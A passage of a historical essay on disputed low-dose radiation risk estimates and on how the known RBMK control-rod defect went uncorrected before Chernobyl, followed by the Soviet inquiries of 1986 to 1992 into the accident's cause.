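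This makes it more likely that some of the children on Weiss's list died because of fallout. It does not explain all the excess deaths he found. Two-thirds of them were among people over 45, and the AEC's argument from dose still holds for most of that group. Even so, the paper deserved publication, because researchers could then have begun a proper comparison of this kind in the 1960s instead of the 1980s.

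The largest body of evidence on small radiation doses spread over many years now comes from nuclear workers. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines records for 309,932 people in France, Britain and the United States, including workers at Hanford. David Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 28,000 of them had died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent for each gray (90 percent confidence interval, 27 to 77 percent), or about half a percent for each rad. A companion paper in 2024 reported that the death rate from leukemia, excluding one chronic type, rose by about 270 percent for each gray.

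The researchers lacked smoking records for most of the workers, but leaving out lung cancer made little difference to the result. Among people who had received less than 10 rads, the increase for each rad was higher, though much less certain. These figures give little support to the argument AEC scientists had made against Gofman and Tamplin that small doses are harmless if spread out.

Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate has held up well. Radiation protection authorities now assume about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer for each sievert. If 200 million people each received 0.17 rem a year, that would mean about 17,000 deaths a year. The agreement is partly luck, because their figure of 1 percent a rad was about twice the INWORKS estimate, but they counted only the first 30 years of exposure, which roughly cancels the error. Their later figure of 32,000 deaths now looks about double what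 it should be. Both estimates are for a dose that the American public never received from nuclear power.

Mancuso, Stewart and Kneale were right that radiation at doses within the legal limits could give workers cancer, but they overestimated the risk. By the INWORKS estimate, it takes about 190 rads, not 12, to double the risk of dying of a solid cancer. The Hanford men had received little more than 1 rad on average. That would account for perhaps four of the 670 cancer deaths, rather than the forty or so that the three had calculated, and a study of that size could not have detected so few.

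Stewart spent years trying to get the workers' records for another analysis. In 1990 the Department of Energy agreed to release them to her. Around the end of that year, it transferred most of its worker health studies to the Department of Health and Human Services, which did not run reactors or weapons plants.

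## Getting a known reactor defect corrected: the RBMK before Chernobyl

A reactor defect is easier to prove than harm from small radiation doses, which can be disputed for decades because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. In late 1983, Soviet engineers starting up two new RBMK reactors found that emergency rods could briefly raise the power as they began to move. By early February 1984, two institutes had described the effect in writing, and one of them had notified the power station directors. The rods were still in service on 26 April 1986, when an operator at Chernobyl's Unit 4 pressed the emergency button with almost all the rods withdrawn. The reactor was destroyed within seconds.

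The fullest account of the earlier warnings comes from a Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, which reported in 1991. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints the report in English. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, so he had some reason to be hard on the designers, but he drew on their own letters and studies.

### The institutes, the ministries and the stations

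The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, was responsible for the RBMK. The ministry's design institute, NIKIET, headed by Nikolai Dollezhal, was Chief Design Engineer and designed the core and the control rods. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, headed by the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, was Scientific Manager. Its physicists calculated how the reactor would behave and advised on its safety. Another institute, Gidroproekt, designed the rest of the station.

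A government decree of September 1966 made the weapons ministry responsible for the reactor's design, research, fuel and startup, and the Ministry of Energy and Electrification responsible for running the stations. In practice the weapons ministry kept control of the first station, near Leningrad, while the energy ministry ran Chernobyl, Kursk and Smolensk. The people who learned most from operating the first RBMK therefore worked for a different ministry from those who operated most of the others.

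Planners comparing reactors for Chernobyl found that the RBMK had worse engineering and economic figures than either a gas-cooled reactor or a pressurized-water reactor. The two ministries chose the gas-cooled design in September 1968, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. The weapons ministry had approved the RBMK's technical design in 1967, and the designers did not rework it for any later station.

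### How steam raises the power

A chain reaction runs steadily when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. If the average is k, physicists define reactivity as

(k − 1) / k

At zero reactivity the power is constant, and above zero it rises. A small share of the neutrons, written β, appear seconds after a fission instead of immediately. In an RBMK with partly used fuel, β is about half a percent. These late neutrons slow the reaction enough for people and machinery to control it, but only while reactivity stays below β. Above β, the reaction can grow without them, and each generation of neutrons takes roughly a thousandth of a second. At a reactivity of 2β, the power would grow more than a hundredfold in a second if nothing else changed.

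The RBMK uses graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. In most Western reactors the water slows the neutrons too, so boiling weakens the reaction, as the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* explains. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing neutrons when the water boils. More steam can therefore mean more power, which makes more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", so the measure of this effect is called the void coefficient.

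A new RBMK did not have the problem, because its fuel channels held over 200 extra absorbers. Operators removed them as the fuel burned. At Leningrad's first reactor, turning all the water to steam would have changed reactivity by −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place and by +5.1β with 32. Measurements at Chernobyl's first two reactors gave almost the same range.

Accounts differ on what the designers expected. The IAEA's advisers report that the design documents gave a negative void coefficient throughout the reactor's life. The 1991 commission found that the designers foresaw a large positive value once the fuel was well used, and accepted it to get more energy from each load of uranium. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry in 1986, told the CPSU Politburo that the real figure was twice the design figure, which fits the commission's account better.

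The designers badly miscalculated what would happen if a large pipe broke and the core lost its water. They predicted that reactivity would rise to +2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, the first in 1980, gave +5β with all the water gone.

The reactor's behavior was least understood at low power. Staff at Chernobyl measured its response to a rise in power only near full power, where the response was slightly negative and therefore reassuring. At low power, the same extra heat produces a much larger volume of steam. According to the commission, nobody had measured or calculated the void coefficient below half power, and no rule before the accident set a minimum power for running the reactor.

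### Rods that could add reactivity

Unit 4 had 211 control rods. Most entered from above, and their upper sections absorbed neutrons. A 4.5-meter length of graphite, called a displacer, hung below the absorber. The displacer made each rod more effective by keeping out water, which would otherwise fill the channel as the absorber left and continue absorbing neutrons.

The core was seven meters high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and 1.25 meters below. When the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top, but at the bottom graphite replaced water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there increased. This was the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

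At 0.4 meters a second, a rod took about three seconds to push the water out of the bottom of the channel and 18 seconds to enter the core fully. The absorber at the top could not reliably cancel the effect at the bottom, because the core was so large that its two halves could behave almost like separate reactors, especially when xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up between them. In some conditions a layer of core only 0.7 meters thick could sustain a chain reaction by itself.

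Whether this was dangerous depended largely on how many rods were fully withdrawn. Operators tracked the rods using the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorption left in them as an equivalent number of standard rods. Twenty rods inserted halfway, for example, might give a margin of about ten. Calculations made after the accident show the effect of an emergency shutdown at different margins.

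| Margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 rods | Reactivity falls by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reactivity is positive for the first eight seconds |

Chernobyl's rules required operators to get the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with a reactivity margin under 26 rods, and to shut it down immediately at 15. The margin at the time of the accident was about eight rods. The control room had no gauge for it. A computer calculated the margin from about 4,000 readings, which took at least five minutes, so the result was of little use while conditions were changing.

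The rules did not explain that the emergency rods depended on the margin. Operators thought they needed the margin to keep power evenly spread across the core, which was true, but a low margin also made the void coefficient more positive. A 1983 safety report for later units at Chernobyl suggested that the exact figure mattered little, since it allowed the chief engineer to approve up to three days of operation below the normal minimum and banned operation only below ten rods.

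### From the first draft to the Leningrad accident

The earliest version of the reactor had better rods. A 1965 draft called for 212 rods, including 68 emergency rods, with seven-meter absorbers that covered the full height of the core. The approved technical design had 179 rods, most with six-meter absorbers, and only 20 emergency rods. In the final drawings, most absorbers were five meters long. The commission gives no reason for the cuts. The draft shows that NIKIET had at least considered a rod that reached the bottom of the core, though it was not a warning.

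Soviet rules introduced in 1974 required the designers to list every departure from the safety rules and get official approval for each one. The safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 contained no such list, and three state bodies approved it between January and May 1975. The commission later found that the design broke nine articles of these rules. Because the report listed no violations, nobody worked out precautions to make up for them.

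On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad's first reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The operators were running with a margin well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The weapons ministry evidently suspected that the defect was not the whole cause, because in May 1976 it set up its own commission to refine the RBMK's safety requirements.

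That commission was concerned that steam would increase rapidly if a pipe broke. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster emergency system to counter the reactivity this would add. The commission recommended that NIKIET study the Kurchatov Institute's calculations, check with Kurchatov whether the existing rods were adequate, and speed up experiments. The recommendations went to the right people, but the reactors still had no faster emergency system when Unit 4 exploded ten years later.

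The designers did respond in other ways. In 1976 they decided to enrich the fuel from 1.8 to 2 percent uranium-235, which makes the core more stable, and to add automatic controls for separate parts of it. With a void coefficient near +5β, the power could tilt from one side of the core to the other in about three minutes. But as the new fuel burned, the coefficient climbed back towards +5β, and the fuel in Unit 4 had reached that stage by April 1986. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the limits of 26 and 15 rods also date from after the Leningrad accident. The article defends the Chernobyl operators, so there was no obvious reason to invent a detail that gives the designers some credit.

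The other stations did not learn why the limits existed. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's former director, told the Politburo in July 1986 that his staff had not known of the Leningrad accident and he had not known the reason for the 15-rod limit. He was defending himself, but the 1991 commission also found that officials had withheld the real causes from those in charge of operating the RBMKs.

### Proposals and warnings, 1977 to 1983

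On 22 February 1977, NIKIET proposed that an emergency signal should also drive the reactor's shortened rods into the core from below, where they would have absorbed neutrons in the region where the falling displacers added reactivity. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received the change. The commission describes the proposal as a remedy for the positive scram effect. If that was its purpose at the time, NIKIET knew of the effect more than six years before the tests of 1983. But the commission was writing with hindsight and dates the discovery to those tests, so the proposal may have had a more general aim. NIKIET also proposed an experimental rod with a seven-meter absorber, but it was never used.

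A 1980 NIKIET study reported that a low reactivity margin, heavily used fuel and a higher flow of cooling water all made the reactor less stable. It also reported that at low power the reaction could concentrate so strongly in one part of the core that rods there became tens of times more effective than rods elsewhere. All of these conditions were present in Unit 4 on the night it exploded. The designers used the study in the safety analysis for a later stage of Chernobyl, but did not use it to set a minimum power level or a new shutdown rule for the reactors already running.

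In September 1982 a fuel channel broke apart in Chernobyl's Unit 1 and threw fuel into the surrounding graphite. The energy ministry removed the chief engineer and reprimanded Bryukhanov, but according to Shcherbina, the ministry's investigation did not establish the cause or who was responsible. The accident was a second sign that an RBMK could damage its own fuel, though Bryukhanov overstated the likeness when he later called it "the exact same situation" as the 1986 disaster.

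The KGB was also worried about the stations. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a February 1979 KGB report to the Party's Central Committee and a March report by V. Frolov, who managed the Committee's machine-building department. According to their titles, both dealt with shortcomings in Chernobyl's construction, which usually meant poor building work.

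In May 1983, a KGB officer in Moscow called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous nuclear stations in the country (Samoilov, 1983, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*). He was concerned that a main pipe could break and empty the cooling circuit in 10 to 25 seconds. Several older reactors had no emergency system to flood the core, and it was almost impossible to add a protective shell to an RBMK after it was built.

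Samoilov's memorandum does not prove that the KGB foresaw Chernobyl, although it is sometimes cited as proof. He identified the right type of reactor but did not mention control rods or the void coefficient, so following the memorandum would not have corrected the rods. His list of reactors without core flooding included Chernobyl's Units 1 and 2, but not Unit 4. He also did not name a recipient.

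### The tests of late 1983 and the two letters

Before a new reactor produces power, its staff measure how much each control rod changes the reactivity. Measurements at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4 in November and December 1983 showed that rods moving down from the top at first added reactivity. The commissions in charge of the two startups proposed limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods, and redesigning the rods to remove the water beneath them.

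On 23 December, the month Unit 4 went into service, the Kurchatov Institute wrote a letter about the effect, probably to NIKIET. It described an ordinary way the danger could arise. If one of the station's two turbines stopped, the reactor would drop to half power, xenon would build up, and the margin would fall while the power became uneven from top to bottom. An emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. The institute thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations." It asked for new rods, a study of shutdowns using the measured behavior of the rods, and a limit on withdrawn rods until both were done. The 1991 commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident.

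NIKIET responded to the problem in a notice dated 2 February 1984, though not necessarily in reply to the letter. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published an unofficial translation. The website's introduction attributes the notice to the Ignalina operators, but it is on NIKIET letterhead, NIKIET's deputy head, Yu. M. Cherkashov, signed it, and the commission cites a NIKIET letter of the same date. The mailing list included the directors of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, as well as V. A. Sidorenko, who was then apparently at the Kurchatov Institute and by 1986 was among the heads of the state nuclear regulator.

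Cherkashov explained the cause correctly and proposed several remedies, including a longer joint between absorber and displacer to eliminate the water column. He also suggested returning to rods with no displacer, cooled by a thin film of water, which the designers had planned but dropped for lack of testing. Another proposal was to make the core one meter shorter, which would also have saved uranium.

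But he wrote calmly, calling the effect "a known phenomenon" and saying that decisions about it had already been made. He reported that nobody had ever seen reactivity rise when all the rods fell together, because some rods were always partly inserted and their effect outweighed that of the rest. He did not mention what would happen if operators had withdrawn nearly all of them. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had trusted the emergency button completely, and a careful reading of the notice might not have changed that.

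The measurements were more worrying than Cherkashov's conclusions. One manual rod added up to 0.01β, and 24 emergency rods together added 0.03β. About 175 manual and emergency rods entered from above. Scaling up from the emergency rods gives a total of about 0.2β, while scaling up from the single manual rod gives about 1.75β, enough for a runaway. Neither estimate is reliable, because the rods affect one another and the result depends on where the neutrons are, but an engineer who made both would have had a strong reason to order a proper calculation.

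NIKIET's temporary safeguard was also too weak, and it never entered the operating rules. It would have let operators withdraw 150 rods completely if they kept the other 61 at least half a meter inside the core. Measured by length alone, 61 rods inserted half a meter equal about four rods inserted fully. The commission likewise found that the rule would have permitted a margin of three to five rods, far below the existing limit of 15.

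The designers had already fixed a few of the rods. The 12 automatic control rods had 2.5 meters of water beneath them, so they could add reactivity over the first 2.5 meters of their travel, compared with 1.5 meters for the manual rods. Engineers had cut the displacers off the automatic rods at every operating reactor, so rods could evidently be modified at a working station.

In December 1984 a government council on nuclear power approved measures to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its experts overlooked some of the features that later destroyed Unit 4. This was the last recorded chance before the accident to correct the design for all the stations at once.

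### What V. P. Volkov is known to have written

Popular accounts of the Chernobyl accident often credit V. P. Volkov with repeated warnings that his superiors ignored. He led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on the safety and reliability of RBMK stations, which made him the closest equivalent to a safety official among the reactor's scientists.

The best evidence is in the commission's report, which the IAEA reprinted, and all of it dates from after the explosion. Volkov wrote to Aleksandrov on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He blamed the core's design and a poor understanding of its physics rather than the operators, and named both the rods and the void coefficient. In a 1987 report he accused the reactor's scientific managers of disregarding repeated signs of the void effect at working stations, and concluded that an accident like Chernobyl had been inevitable.

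He could hardly have identified both faults within five days unless he already knew about them. This does not prove that he had warned anyone himself, because his institute had described the rod effect in a 1983 letter. He may have helped write that letter, which the commission cites without naming a signatory. Given his post, he quite likely did give an earlier warning, but the evidence for his letters of May 1986 is much stronger than for anything he may have written before them.

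### Dollezhal's article on siting

In 1979 Dollezhal raised a different danger in *Kommunist*, the Party's main theoretical journal. He objected to building so many nuclear stations near cities and to crowding many reactors onto one site. According to a 1986 Politburo discussion, he wanted new stations in the north, far from large populations.

The leaders of both ministries rejected the warnings as unfounded. Frolov, presumably the same official who had reported on Chernobyl's construction, wrote that Dollezhal was exaggerating and that his opinion was not official. Planners kept expanding Chernobyl, which had four reactors running and two more under construction by 1986. After the accident, A. G. Meshkov, the first deputy head of the weapons ministry, told the Politburo that Dollezhal had been right to warn against putting too many reactors in one place.

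Remote sites would have exposed fewer people to an accident but would not have made one less likely. Nobody at the Politburo meeting suggested that the article had discussed the control rods, for which Dollezhal's institute was responsible. A public appeal was a reasonable way to influence where the government built its stations, since he could not decide that himself, but he had far more power to redesign a control rod.

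His later defense of the reactor suggests he misunderstood how the stations were running it. Nuclear Engineering International quotes him as writing that special absorbers kept the void coefficient under control, as the operating instructions strictly required. According to the magazine's article, the instructions contained no such requirement. Unit 4 had only one additional absorber left in its core.

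### Why the rods stayed in service

Secrecy is the most popular explanation for the failure to correct the defect, and it fits the Leningrad accident well but the events of 1984 much less well. After the accident, officials blamed a faulty channel and kept the real causes from other stations. In 1984, however, NIKIET itself mailed the stations an accurate description of the rods. The censors also let the Party's own journal publish Dollezhal's criticism of where nuclear plants were built. The people who could change the rods had the information that operators needed and lacked.

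Compartmentation also only partly explains why the defect went uncorrected. Even in 1984, NIKIET addressed the other institutes by post-box number to hide what they were. The division between the two ministries helps explain why Chernobyl's staff knew so little about Leningrad. But the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET were both entitled to know everything about the reactor, and they exchanged studies of it for years.

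Production pressure shaped the original design. The designers accepted a positive void coefficient so that the fuel would last longer. They also rejected the usual principle that an emergency signal should shut a reactor down quickly, because an RBMK might supply a large share of a region's electricity. They designed the emergency system to make a controlled reduction in power in most emergencies, and to drop all the rods only if the station lost its own power supply. The commission concluded that they had judged the system by its effect on electricity supply, although its purpose was nuclear safety.

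Cost is a less convincing reason for leaving the rods unchanged after 1983. A full correction was expensive because rods and absorbers left in the core use up neutrons, so operators need more enriched fuel. Shcherbina acknowledged that the changes after the accident would make the stations less economical. But a temporary limit on how many rods operators could withdraw mainly required new instructions, and the engineers already had a list of remedies.

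| Measure | When proposed | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Faster emergency system | 1976 | 24 additional rods, able to act within 2.5 seconds |
| Shortened rods inserted on an emergency signal | 1977 | Added to the program of changes for all RBMKs |
| No water beneath the displacers | 1983 | New rods without the water column |
| Limit on fully withdrawn rods | 1983 | Rods entering from above kept at least 1.2 meters inside the core |

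The ministries announced the main changes less than six weeks after the explosion. They could not have finished all the engineering by then, but some of the new limits needed very little.

Nobody had a good estimate of the danger because Soviet computing was weak. Predicting how power would shift inside such a large core required a three-dimensional model of the neutrons, water and steam. Soviet institutes had such models only shortly before the accident, and their computers were badly out of date. Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that Aleksandrov had complained to him that theoretical studies of the reactor had been halted and were unfunded. Meshkov replied that the necessary resources had been provided. But the institutes had measured the void coefficient since 1973 and the rod effect since at least 1983, so they could have imposed a cautious limit first and calculated afterwards, as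 the Kurchatov Institute had proposed.

The best explanation for the delay is that the designers did not believe a reactor would ever enter the dangerous state. The IAEA's advisers reached this conclusion about the positive scram effect, and the calm tone of Cherkashov's notice is consistent with it. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute admitted in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had persuaded Soviet specialists that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Efim Slavsky, the minister who had built those reactors, was still making this argument to the Politburo in July 1986, when he said that there were dozens of RBMK-type reactors and they worked well.

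The reactor could be dangerous even if operators obeyed every instruction. The commission described a reactor at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods. A disturbance on the electrical grid triggers an automatic reduction to 200 or 300 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of full power. Xenon builds up, and about an hour later the margin is below 15 rods. The rules then require a shutdown, which could destroy the reactor. Anyone who had studied such shutdowns carefully, as the Kurchatov Institute advised, should have found this case.

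The commission was somewhat inconsistent about how much the designers understood. In one passage it wrote that they were well aware of the possible dangerous consequences. In its summary of the design it concluded that they knew of the defects but had never calculated the effects and did not realize that they could cause a disaster. The summary is easier to reconcile with the letters. NIKIET openly informed others of the problem and proposed expensive remedies, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to hide a known danger of explosion. Nuclear Engineering International's article is hostile to the designers, but it also concludes that they probably knew about the fault without clearly understanding what it could do.

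But ignorance is a weak excuse, because the Kurchatov Institute's letter shows that its staff had recognized that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity, suspected that there were worse cases, and asked for the calculations. Valery Legasov, Aleksandrov's deputy, told the Politburo that specialists had known about the RBMK's weak spot for 15 years. He did not identify it in the published notes, but he probably meant the void coefficient, since no RBMK was running yet in 1971. Yet Shcherbina told the same meeting that officials had believed the safety question was resolved, and he cited a Kurchatov Institute publication to which Legasov had contributed.

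It was also unclear who had to act on a warning. The Kurchatov Institute could recommend new rods, but NIKIET controlled their design. The stations had to use the rods they were given and could make no important change to a reactor without the consent of both institutes and other authorities. If a director disagreed with them, his only real alternative was to shut down the reactor, and at Chernobyl the director's pay depended on electricity output.

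## Finding the cause when the designers hold the data: Chernobyl, 1986 to 1992

The weapons ministry, whose institutes had designed the RBMK, also led the first inquiry into the explosion. A. G. Meshkov, the ministry's first deputy head, chaired a commission that gave the first official explanation on 5 May 1986, nine days after the accident. The commission blamed a breakdown in the flow of cooling water, which had let the fuel channels fill with steam. By the end of the month, the pumps' designers had studied how the pumps ran that night and could not confirm this explanation.

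At the end of May, Armen Abagyan, who headed the energy ministry's institute for nuclear plant operation, and seven colleagues sent an addendum to the official report. They blamed the control rods, the positive void coefficient and poor operating information, and they also blamed the staff for leaving too few rods in the core. Most of the causes they listed are still accepted, although their ministry ran the station and so had an interest in blaming the design.

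The dispute went to a scientific council chaired by Anatoly Aleksandrov, the head of the Kurchatov Institute. According to Nikolai Shteynberg's 1991 commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, the council met twice in June and blamed the accident entirely on staff errors.

### The Politburo session of 3 July 1986

Boris Shcherbina's government commission ranked above both ministries. He told the CPSU Politburo that the commission's members had agreed unanimously on two causes: gross breaches of the rules by the staff and serious flaws in the reactor. He said the staff's mistakes were more important, but he also explained that the control rods could speed up the reaction when they first entered the core, and he called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous". He wanted to finish six that were under construction and then build no more.

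Some of his own figures fit poorly with the emphasis on staff. Chernobyl had gone through 104 emergency shutdowns in five years, and he attributed only 35 of them to staff negligence.

Meshkov said that Shcherbina had described the causes objectively, then insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev asked why, in that case, Meshkov had signed a document recommending that they stop producing it. Efim Slavsky, the minister, interrupted to say that they had never signed it. Gorbachev also told Meshkov he had heard that Meshkov tried to conceal obvious facts during the investigation.

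Slavsky called the accident a "hand-made explosion" and said the test that preceded it was senseless. The staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The 1991 commission found that NIKIET, the design institute in Slavsky's own ministry, had proposed using the turbine in this way, and that the arrangement should have been tested before Unit 4 went into service.

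In top-secret remarks, Valery Legasov, Aleksandrov's deputy, took a middle position. He said the reactor fell short of Soviet and international requirements and accepted some of the blame, but he would not call it a bad design, because requirements had been different when engineers developed it. He also said its weak spot had been known for 15 years.

### What the delegation told Vienna

Legasov presented the Soviet account at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. The written report gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of operating rules by the staff. The delegation disclosed the positive void coefficient but did not explain that the emergency rods could add reactivity, which Shcherbina had told the Politburo less than eight weeks earlier.

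The IAEA's advisers also wrongly wrote in their 1986 report that normal procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat, which made the test at 200 megawatts look like a serious violation. Soviet experts had told them this in conversation during the week after the meeting, but on 3 July Shcherbina had described the 700-megawatt limit as new. The mistake may have been innocent, because the ban existed by late August and an expert who described it in the present tense would have been telling the truth.

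The advisers later admitted that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives. They also lacked the evidence to judge whether the operating rules suited the reactor. They had warned in 1986, however, that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

The delegation had nevertheless supplied enough figures for outsiders to notice a gap in its explanation. Foreign analysts had trouble reproducing the surge with the void coefficient alone, because the power had been concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, where steam had a weaker effect. They proposed that the control rods had also added reactivity. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, although their paper there still supported the official account.

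Legasov almost certainly knew about the rods when he spoke in Vienna, because he had attended the Politburo session. His institute also compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and rejected all but the rods. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Shteynberg dated this work to May and June 1986. The institute approved its report only after the Vienna account had gone to the IAEA. The report repeated the sentence about an improbable combination of violations, but added that those violations had revealed deficiencies in the reactor and its rods.

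It is much less clear who decided to leave the rods out. Shteynberg guesses that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. He says that Abagyan did not hide his view of the cause at the Vienna meeting. If so, Abagyan probably shared it privately, because the IAEA's advisers wrote that their 1986 account would have been different if they had learned about the rods at the meeting. Legasov killed himself in April 1988, before Shteynberg's commission could question him.

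### The trial of the station's staff

In July 1987, in the town of Chernobyl, the Soviet Supreme Court tried six men from the station. It sentenced three to ten years in a labor camp: Viktor Bryukhanov, the director; Nikolai Fomin, the chief engineer; and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had run the test. The other three received shorter terms. None of the defendants was a designer. After the trial, any official who reopened the question of what caused the accident would also cast doubt on the convictions.

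### Shteynberg's commission

The state nuclear regulator reopened the question anyway. Shteynberg had become Chernobyl's chief engineer after the accident and then moved to the regulator. In 1989 he told its head, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had information contradicting the Vienna report. One of the regulator's inspectors, Aleksandr Yadrikhinsky, had already concluded that the designers had broken nuclear safety rules. Malyshev agreed to an inquiry but warned that it could have serious political consequences, so it had to rest on verified information. The regulator appointed the commission on 27 February 1990.

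According to Shteynberg, the managers of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over the diagnostic data from the reactor's control devices and would not let him see the staff's operating logs. He went to the Supreme Court instead, and its deputy chairman let the commission copy the evidence from the criminal case. The papers were contaminated, and the court kept them in a separate room. The commission also had the records from the station's computer, which specialists had decoded on a similar machine at the Smolensk station.

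Shteynberg's interview is the only evidence of the refusal, which the commission left out of its report. He had reason to dislike the designers, but he also said that specialists from the weapons ministry had produced most of the important technical studies, several of them at his request. That he gave them this credit makes his complaint about their managers more believable. Georgy Kopchinsky, an official at the Council of Ministers, could not support the work openly but asked managers not to obstruct it.

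Even the full records had large gaps. The computer's main recording program stored the positions of only nine of the 211 control rods and did not store the reactor's power. It had also stopped three times in the last hour. Experts had to calculate the reactivity margin afterwards. They got 1.9 rods using a standard power curve and 6 to 8 using the measured one.

In the Vienna version, closing the turbine's steam valves started a rise in power, which might have prompted the staff to press the emergency button. Shteynberg's commission found no such rise in the records, and no other reason for anyone to intervene in the 36 seconds between the closing of the valves and the pressing of the button. It concluded that pressing the button had started the runaway by sending the rods into the core.

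In the interview, Shteynberg said that the operator had pressed the button because the test was over and the shift supervisor had ordered a shutdown. That is plausible, but his commission could not establish the reason. He also said that nobody had disabled any automatic systems, but his commission recorded that the staff had disconnected the emergency cooling and blocked one of the automatic shutdown signals.

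The commission listed four written rules that the staff had broken. It thought that running the reactor with too few rods in the core had helped cause the disaster, but that disconnecting the emergency cooling and leaving a protection setting unchanged had made no difference. It was less sure about the fourth breach, excessive flow through some pumps, but doubted that this had made the disaster worse.

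The commission also blamed production pressure. Pay and penalties at nuclear stations favored output over safety, and the commission thought this had encouraged the staff to finish the test no matter what, but it cited no evidence of what anyone on that shift was thinking. The timetable is better evidence of production pressure. On the afternoon of 25 April, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the station to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. The IAEA's advisers counted the long period at half power among the reasons the operators could not later reach the planned test power.

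### The designers' own account

A separate Soviet working group led by Abagyan also reported in 1991. Its members included the directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute, and those two institutes supplied 13 of the 23 members of the committee that approved the report.

The working group accepted that the rods could add reactivity. Shteynberg later said that its report did not differ in principle from his own, which is fair on the physics. But the two reports disagreed about who had broken the rules. The working group wrote that Unit 4's design followed the safety codes of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Shteynberg's commission found many violations in the design of the 1973 and 1974 regulations, which a July 1975 resolution had applied to Units 3 and 4.

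The working group and Shteynberg's commission also disagreed about whether the station had needed outside approval for the test. The working group pointed to station procedures that required managers to clear changes to the reactor's systems with the designers, and with the regulator if the changes affected nuclear safety. Shteynberg's commission thought such a test should have needed approval, but found that the national regulations did not require it. The station needed approval only if the test counted as a change to the reactor's systems. If it did, Shcherbina had been right to criticize the station for not consulting anyone.

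Nobody had fully reproduced the accident by calculation. The working group had three computer models of what happened when the rods were inserted. The power rose to about 3.5 times its starting level in NIKIET's model, about 80 times in the Kurchatov Institute's and about 9 times in the third. None of the models reproduced the alarms that the instruments had recorded three seconds after the operator pressed the button.

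NIKIET had argued in 1990 that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, perhaps failing pumps, must have contributed. Shteynberg's commission replied that the calculations were too sensitive to their assumptions to settle the matter. In one study, a 20 percent change in the assumed starting distribution of power made the difference between 5 and 40 fuel assemblies reaching the point of failure. This was a good answer to NIKIET, but the same sensitivity meant the calculations could not prove the commission's version either.

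### The corrections of 1992

The IAEA's advisers published their revised report in November 1992, with both Soviet reports in full as annexes. The table gives the advisers' main corrections.

| 1986 report | 1992 revision |
|---|---|
| Procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts | No such ban existed, though there should have been one |
| An operator's error made the power fall to 30 megawatts | There was apparently no operator error as such |
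| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could allow it, and had done so |
| Staff blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Staff disabled the shutdown signal for low water in the steam drums | They left it at a lower setting, where it still worked |
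| Too few rods in the core broke the rules | This was still a violation, but far more dangerous than the advisers had realized |

The fourth correction also changes the significance of the 36-second delay Shcherbina had reported to the Politburo, between the closing of the turbine valves and the order to stop the reactor. The delay sounded fatal, but if the rods caused the runaway, an earlier order would probably have destroyed the reactor earlier.

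The advisers still thought that the staff had taken critical actions that were "most ill judged", especially the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power. They also thought it reprehensible that nobody had corrected the fault in the rods, although it had been known for so long. They considered the rods probably decisive, but said that the final trigger might never be known for certain. They said this did not really matter, because several of the reactor's weaknesses could have led to the same result.

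### Dyatlov's objections

The correction about the fall in power has the weakest support. It relies partly on a private message from Dyatlov, who had been in charge that night and had gone to prison for it. He told the advisers that the control system had not worked properly. Shteynberg's commission, their other source, gave the cause as unknown in one passage, but in another wrote that the engineer at the controls had reacted too slowly and let the power fall.

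Shcherbina had earlier told the Politburo that Dyatlov, then critically ill in hospital, had testified that he ordered the reactor stopped but that Leonid Toptunov, the engineer at the controls, did not carry out the order in time. Toptunov had already died of radiation sickness. After Dyatlov was released from prison, he argued that the designers were to blame for the explosion.

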